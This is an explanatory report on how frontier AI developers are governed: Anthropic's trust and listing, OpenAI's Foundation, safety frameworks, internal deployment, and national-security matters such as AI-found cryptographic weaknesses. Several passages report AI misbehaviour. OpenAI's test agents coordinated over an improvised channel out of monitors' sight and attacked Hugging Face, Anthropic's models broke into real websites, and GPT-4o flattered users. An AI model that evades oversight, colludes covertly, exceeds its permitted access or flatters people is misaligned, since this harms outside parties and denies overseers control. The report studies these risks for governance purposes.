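Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, none of whom could have a financial interest in the company. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

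Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust and is the only original trustee still serving. In late October 2026, the others were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its first trustees included Christiano, who could question engineers about a model's risks as a fellow specialist. The current trustees may have to rely more on Anthropic's explanations.

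The trust cannot veto a release. Its trustees can advise the company and choose directors, who can give orders. Anthropic's October filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, through the directors. The trustees also have weaker rights to information than Kolter has at OpenAI. According to loops, Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

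A foundation or trust that works through directors also has to keep their seats filled. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned from the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. loops found that under the charter in force that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties. He could therefore have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a dangerous model, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

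### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it needed a way to correct mistakes. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages. The charter that loops examined in early October 2026 contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

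The November listing made it much harder for outside investors to use any such override, because the founders now hold just over half of general shareholder votes and no supermajority is possible without them. The trust kept its four seats, but Anthropic attached a further condition to one of them.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains how the condition works. One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to Anthropic's employees. They vote through their Class E shares, which have no claim on profits, and this appears to be the most important decision they can vote on.

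This probably explains why Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Suppose the board votes on releasing a risky model. The three directors whom the founders can elect support the release, three of the trust's directors oppose it, and the designated director sides with the founders. The trust tries to replace the designated director, but the nominating committee refuses. If the employees support the committee, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. If they support the trust, it can replace the designated director with someone who will vote against the release.

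The founders therefore cannot defeat the trust without the nominating committee, a majority of voting employees and a designated director who already agrees with them. The trust fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders.

The trust's power has strengthened the founders' position on the nominating committee. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A founder therefore helps decide whether to contest the trust's choice.

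The employees' vote gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It is a better way to settle a dispute than a mass resignation, because employees can reject the trust's choice without quitting. It could also help the trust, since engineers who think a model is dangerous can vote to let the trust replace a director who disagrees. But many employees own Anthropic stock and would lose money if delaying a model lowered its price.

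Once the founders leave and their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so no single annual election can replace all the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

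### The "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in a 2026 paper that guardians who cannot easily be removed may harm investors and defeat their own mission. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board for the brand. The board's members chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino reports Fried and Reiter's argument along with an interview with Fried.

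In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's announced, despite Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counter-boycotts, and several American states sold pension fund holdings worth nearly $1 billion. Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value over the following months. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

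The guardians did end up with the opposite of what they wanted, but the case is weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Unilever also faced rising ingredient prices and, in January 2022, made an unpopular attempt to buy a large consumer health business, so the boycott cannot explain the whole fall in its value. Too much power does not fully explain the guardians' failure either, because Unilever owned the business and could give the disputed rights away without their consent. With a veto over that deal, they might have got their way, although at a higher cost to Unilever.

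Jesse Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, yet Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and leading safety researchers followed. This fits the theory if the directors acted mainly for safety, which the independent review disputed. Some of the researchers might have left anyway as OpenAI became more commercial.

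The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and shareholders cannot vote them out. Since the restructuring, their safety committee has delayed at least some models without any known revolt by staff or investors. Jesse Fried attributes the lack of conflict to Altman having chosen the current board, and warns that later directors may be less agreeable. If Fried's explanation is right, the committee has avoided conflict partly because it has not yet opposed Altman on anything he considers essential.

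Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because, as they understood it before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried called this a "kill switch" and expected it to make trustees back down before a dispute became serious. The founders' voting majority has since weakened that argument, because founders and employees are now the people best placed to restrain the trust. They understand the models better than most investors, but they also make the decisions that the trust is supposed to check.

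AI Lab Watch's blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the listing, took the opposite view of removable guardians. It objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. On this view, a guardian that investors can dismiss offers no protection, because it will act only when they would have agreed anyway. Jesse Fried, who defends the kill switch, partly concedes the point, since he values the switch for making trustees back off when investors strongly object. Investors might object most strongly to a long and expensive delay, which is also when the public would most need the trust to persist.

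Trustees who can be removed may still be useful if removing them takes long enough. Suppose trustees could halt a release at once, and investors needed a two-thirds vote at a meeting with 60 days' notice to dismiss them. In those two months, the trustees could publish their reasons and outside experts could test the model. Investors would have to defend a vote to release it, but they could still remove trustees who were acting foolishly. This would be a poor safeguard against a danger that took years to prove, but better than a trust that investors could abolish overnight.

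Three companies are too few to settle the dispute, especially as one was an ice cream maker and another has yet to face a serious test. A broader definition of a guardian would add the foundations that have controlled large Danish companies for decades, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation forced out most of the board in a dispute over how quickly to change the company's direction, and neither the staff nor the investors reversed the decision. But that foundation was trying to improve the business and owned more than a quarter of it. A guardian that gives up profit to prevent harm to strangers will find it harder to win the support of staff and investors, and Anthropic's trustees, unlike the Danish foundation, have no money of their own at stake.

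## Who decides on training, release and safety inside a company

Directors and trustees usually learn about a new model after managers have made most of the decisions about it. The rules for those decisions are in the company's safety framework, a public document that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what protections it promises and who approves a model. But the company writes the framework and can change it, so any authority it gives a safety officer or outside reviewer may not last.

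### From training to withdrawal

A new model begins with pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of text over weeks or months. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The chief executive and the heads of research decide when to start and how much computing to use. They have results from smaller trial models but cannot test the new model before it is trained. Researchers can object, and the board can stop the run if it hears of the problem in time. Safety frameworks mostly apply later, once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels.

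Staff start using early versions of a model long before the public can, a practice called internal deployment. Research managers can often approve it based on a few early tests. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview's behaviour before connecting it to internal tools that let it act on company systems. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its safety policy and must approve relevant development and deployment decisions. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took that post in October 2024. A co-founder can oppose the chief executive more easily than a junior manager could, but shares the chief executive's financial interest in the company's success.

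More people help decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different departments reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. Altman or his delegate can reject the recommendation, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule their decision.

At Anthropic, specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards.

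If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This gives the trustees a veto they otherwise lack. The veto is fragile because the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, including whether that argument plays a "major role", and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

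A right to object has little effect if managers give more weight to other evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

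OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. Anthropic could likewise switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, although the US government made that decision. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the decision to release a model like Meta's Llama is final.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their own frameworks in 2025 and may have revised them since. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the release of a dangerous model only after an internal governance body had accepted a written argument that it was safe enough. The same review applied to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's framework let a leadership team approve a model, demand more protection or stop its development. xAI's framework relied more on test scores. One condition for release was that a model should lie less than half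 the time on a test that pressures models to lie, which is a low bar. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

| Company | Training and internal use | Who decides on release | Main information | Who can object | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and research managers; the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and model tests | Staff and outside reviewers | The board, and sometimes the trust |
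| OpenAI | Chief executive and research managers, with safeguards required for "Critical" models | Chief executive or a delegate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Research managers, with a safety review for some internal uses | Internal governance bodies | A written safety argument | Safety staff | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
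| Meta (2025) | Leadership team, which must stop development at "critical" risk | The same leadership team | Tests and an estimate of remaining risk | Research and product reviewers | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (2025) | Managers responsible for each risk | The same managers | Test scores | Staff, anonymously if they wish | Musk |

The power to overrule in the last three rows comes from ownership and company law, not from the frameworks. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies where a body outside the chief executive's chain of command has a standing right to halt any release on safety grounds.

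### Models that only the company uses

The strongest model in the world may be one that only its developer can use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 was probably the best model anywhere. Anthropic may have withheld it because it was dangerous or too specialised to sell, or because releasing it would have helped competitors.

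An AI model can do more damage inside the company that built it than it can after public release. Inside the company, it works on the code and training data for its successors, and staff may use it without the filters that block dangerous requests from the public. If it has learned to cheat on its tasks, it could pass the habit on to those successors or corrupt the tests meant to detect the cheating. A small group of executives could also use the model against a rival, or for a government, before anyone else knew it existed. A government that reviews models only before their public release would not examine a model that the company never releases.

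Developers have a strong commercial reason to deploy new models internally as early as they can, because the company whose AI is best at AI research may build the next model sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making this the company's core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents shows how little a developer may know about what its own models are doing. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating but did not understand what it meant. Not For Private Gain also cites OpenAI's admission that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

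Anthropic discloses more about internal use than OpenAI does. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, which includes, at a minimum, any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it poses these greater risks. Anthropic makes that determination itself, so a company that wanted to keep a model secret could delay making it.

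The August report does include admissions that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. It also raised the estimated risk of serious misbehaviour by its models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic made this change because of recent cyber security incidents, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz was less reassured. By his account, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests and broke into real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records.

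Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material mattered. The review was a check on what Anthropic tells the public, though METR could not have made the company stop using a model.

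OpenAI has two frameworks, and the one that covers internal use more fully is harder to enforce. Its Preparedness Framework applies to internal models but is voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it violates the newer framework, but Not For Private Gain found that this framework mostly applies to models released outside the company. The newer framework also omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

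### How commitments change

Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, published in 2023, not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards against the dangers the model posed. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic's reason was that a careful company that stopped alone might make the world more dangerous, because others would continue and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused company would also fall behind in safety research, which needs access to the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes goals for its own safety work and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow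 alone.

Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the model will not cause a catastrophe. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will seldom have such a lead, because leading American developers are usually only months apart. A more useful promise is that if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay. This promise could support a joint slowdown, but only if the companies can see enough of one another's work to know who is complying.

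The argument for dropping the old promise is serious, since a company that will not keep a promise under pressure should say so. But the promise was valuable because the company faced pressure from competitors. Every developer can also reason the same way about the others, and if they all do, none will pause. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the change.

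A company can also weaken a commitment by redefining the event that triggers it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one way to meet it is for automation to produce two years' progress in one. If computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, together they improve ninefold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so automation would meet the threshold by producing an 81-fold improvement in a single year.

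On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to exclude a case in which automation greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant or slow it. It said that it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and that this had been hard to define. The change fits that aim, but it came one week before the August report's assessment date for its models. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to alter a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds anyway, because otherwise they will find excuses when they are in a hurry to release something.

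On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the revised threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said a day earlier that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Several of the policy's stricter rules, including compulsory outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only to individual models that have crossed it, so they may take effect only with a later model.

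Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its methods for making models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it would not slow down on its own.

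The delay therefore shows that a leading developer can hold back without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which weakens the case for abandoning the 2023 promise. But the promise required much more than this delay. Anthropic chose how long to wait, can resume whenever it likes and did not have to convince anyone else that its safeguards were ready.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This directly limits internal deployment and gives staff time to find faults before the model can affect its successors. The wait would help with a fault that shows up quickly in tests, but it might not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the agents there had been exchanging messages for almost two months before the attack.

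In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting a chief executive make such decisions at all. He agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants legislation to limit the speed of AI development and require testing. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord in September encouraged other developers to do the same. These evaluators can discover a dangerous internal model before its release, but the company can ignore their findings.

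### Staff, auditors and access to the weights

Employees are best placed to notice a bad decision, and they can harm the company by leaving over it. Staff protests over Project Maven led Google to promise in 2018 that it would not build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. In May 2024, former employees and journalists exposed OpenAI exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms. Employees changed company policy in both cases, but neither case involved stopping an unsafe model.

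Anthropic gives its staff formal ways to object. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full and can compare it with the public version. Staff can report suspected breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, and not to use employment agreements to stop them. The law also protects some employees, but it doesn't cover many disagreements about safety.

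A resignation may remove the person most willing to object. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and whoever replaced him had less time to learn where the problems were. Threatening to resign may also become less effective as AI does more of the research. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company with such a model could survive the kind of mass resignation that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

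Chief scientists have more influence, because a chief executive would struggle to explain why the company's leading expert had objected to a release. In 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading developers signed a letter warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that the world lacked the means to slow down deliberately. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The most senior signatories could already delay models at their own companies, but there is no public record of a chief scientist blocking a release.

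The clearest recent case of a developer stopping its own work followed an accident, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the critical level in cyber operations. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and restarted it on 28 August. The Preparedness Framework may have helped OpenAI recognise the danger, but it did not specify when it would be safe to continue. It was supposed to set out the protections for a critical model in advance, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025 and had to work them out during the pause.

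Internal audits have a weaker record. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses, including tests it had finished three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months, partly because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough work. That may have been sensible, but Anthropic responded to the audit by changing the rule instead of its own behaviour. It now also plans a yearly outside review, which will check whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

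Technical limits can stop someone who would ignore objections. In 2024 Anthropic planned to end permanent access to its model weights, so that an employee would need a colleague's approval and a physical security device to get temporary access. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch thieves and to require a second person to review changes to important software. Such rules make it harder for one person to copy a model or secretly train it to favour someone. In May 2025, however, Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers came from other sources.

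Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that can automate research adopt controls that bind even their chief executives, but it has not promised to do so itself unless others do. These controls would also protect against a government that privately pressed an executive to alter a model, because the executive would need help from several engineers, any of whom could refuse. No developer has published a case in which such a control stopped one of its leaders.

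## How company decisions affect national security

The staff who test a new model sometimes learn of a threat to national security before any government does. They and their managers decide whom to tell, who may use the model and how closely to guard it. Public agencies also come to rely on the model for daily work, so the company's commercial troubles affect them.

### Discovering a danger first

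In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank transfers, military messages and software updates. The first well-documented case was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. An international team designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

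Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, had Mythos Preview study HAWK. Several copies of the model read the published research and ran experiments. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would help an attacker, but not whether an attacker could find one. One copy rejected the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to exploit it. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

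The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remained secure. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys, but the AES attack is still too slow to run, so only experts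 can check the improvement. A company may therefore suspect a danger for weeks before it can tell whether the danger is real.

Nobody was relying on HAWK, so Anthropic could follow the usual procedure for disclosing a flaw. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government an advance copy and published on 28 July. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography already in use.

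Anthropic and OpenAI soon faced that question. In private talks over the summer, both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

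The NSA (2026) nevertheless told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a ministry must keep its messages secret for ten years and needs three years to replace its encryption. If an adversary learns to break the old encryption eight years from now, it can read the messages it collected during those three years while they are still sensitive. A company that kept such a discovery to itself for a year could delay the replacement by a year.

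Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but Soghoian (2026) collects the available clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a method used across much of the internet, was "broken". VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts may be right, because cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes less computation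 than the method was supposed to require, even if nobody yet has enough computing power to carry it out.

The most disputed question is whether the NSA stopped the research. Reuters cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request, one of whom said Anthropic had done so since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request but could not establish whether every company complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

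The Reuters sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and would let the NSA see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman supported a government role, saying that officials should decide "who sees what when".

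Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing cryptography makes it stronger, and the two companies cited her in their statement. The companies found the weaknesses separately, which supports both critics, since a third laboratory could do the same. A pause can still be useful if it gives defenders time to replace their encryption before others find the same weaknesses. But most defenders could not use the weeks between October and the public warning in December, because they did not know they needed to hurry.

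The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American banks may help the agency read a foreign government's messages. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, and would prefer that NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government. The companies could at least compare the NSA's public warning with what they had reported. If every finding went first to the NSA under secrecy rules, few people outside government could make that comparison.

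A board can make prompt disclosure more likely by requiring managers to report a serious discovery to directors and a suitable agency within days. It can also forbid staff to trade on the discovery. Advance knowledge of the December announcement was worth money because Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply afterwards. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is better placed than Anthropic's trustees to ask about such discoveries, but no board can stop a competitor from making the same one.

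### Choosing who gets a model first

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, so a developer decides whom to protect first when it chooses the model's first users. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get a similar model, but other banks have to hope that someone else finds and reports the same flaws.

Developers have staged releases for years. RUSI recounts that OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, when its policy director, Jack Clark, was worried about propaganda. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, whose release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 had much larger consequences for security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 others that maintain important software.

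Starting with these organisations made sense because repairing a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software protects hundreds of millions of people, including many in countries whose governments had no access. Amazon and Google probably belonged on any sensible list too, but they were also Anthropic's shareholders and main suppliers, and outsiders could not check how Anthropic had chosen between less obvious candidates.

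Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, but many other European bodies had to wait for access. In June the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the timeline for AI-enabled attacks was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It urged organisations to use AI to strengthen their defences, but this was difficult for those without access to the best model.

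According to RUSI, Anthropic widened access on 2 June partly to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later the US export order cut those users off again. European leaders met Amodei at the G7 summit soon afterwards, but RUSI found that they did not discuss the order there. The European Commission had announced plans for Europe to build more of its own AI, and a British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK said it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI also points to Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to Anthropic's choices and how much to Washington's, since either could leave an ally without access.

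RUSI does not object to staged access in principle, but it asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how an excluded organisation can appeal. A company could publish the criteria without listing the organisations it chose, and let an independent panel review the choices a few weeks later. This would help if the company worried that appeals would be slow during an emergency, or that a detailed list might tell attackers which organisations were unprotected. Early access also has commercial value for the company, because a bank that rebuilds its security around one model is likely to keep buying it.

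In September OpenAI initially gave only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Managers at several companies are making similar choices. Their boards could require that people with no role in sales choose the early users, and that directors approve any early access for a large shareholder or supplier. Without such rules, the chief executive usually makes these choices, regardless of who controls the votes.

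However, a better board would do little for allied governments. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust is accountable to those governments, and the US government can overrule a company that wants to help them. The advantage of early access also shrinks as competitors catch up, particularly when they publish their models' weights. RUSI found that some open models were already close to the leading systems on cyber tests, although the leading closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of attack.

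### Depending on one supplier

Government use of these models has grown quickly. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave about three million military and civilian staff access to GenAI.mil, a service that started with Google's Gemini.

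These figures measure access and contract ceilings better than dependence. An agency with one use that it cannot stop is more dependent than an agency with hundreds of minor uses that it can manage without. Dependence develops as staff write instructions that suit one model, connect it to their records and test it for errors. If the model becomes unavailable, they must repeat much of this work with another, and so must contractors who have built products on it.

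Replacing an AI supplier can take a government months. The clearest example came in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their military use. The government gave most agencies six months to stop, according to Fried. Anthropic had also been the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on classified networks, where replacements take longer because each one needs security approval.

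Outages come without such notice. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If an agency could switch instantly to a second service with the same record, and the two failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. But they may fail together, because several developers rent computers from the same cloud companies. An agency that buys both Claude and Gemini, for example, may depend on Google's data centres for both.

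A supplier can also change the model while the service keeps running. In July 2025 a change to Grok's instructions led it to post antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI. An agency can protect itself by staying on one version until it has tested the next, but developers eventually retire old versions. The agency could instead run a copy on its own servers, which would keep working during a dispute but would soon fall behind newer models.

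Another risk is that prices will rise. The $1 offers were introductory, and an agency that has reorganised its work around a model has little bargaining power when the offer ends. The government is also a less important customer to these companies than its size suggests. A $200 million contract is about 0.25% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its public share sale. Threatening to switch suppliers may therefore have little effect, although the US government has other ways to apply pressure.

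Insolvency would be harder to manage. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company can usually abandon contracts that cost it money, leaving customers with a claim for damages but no working service. Some customers who license software can keep using it, but this right is of little use to those who only send questions to the supplier's servers. Creditors would want to sell the model weights to the highest bidder. The government could block a foreign buyer on security grounds, but it might have to pay for the computers itself until it found an acceptable buyer.

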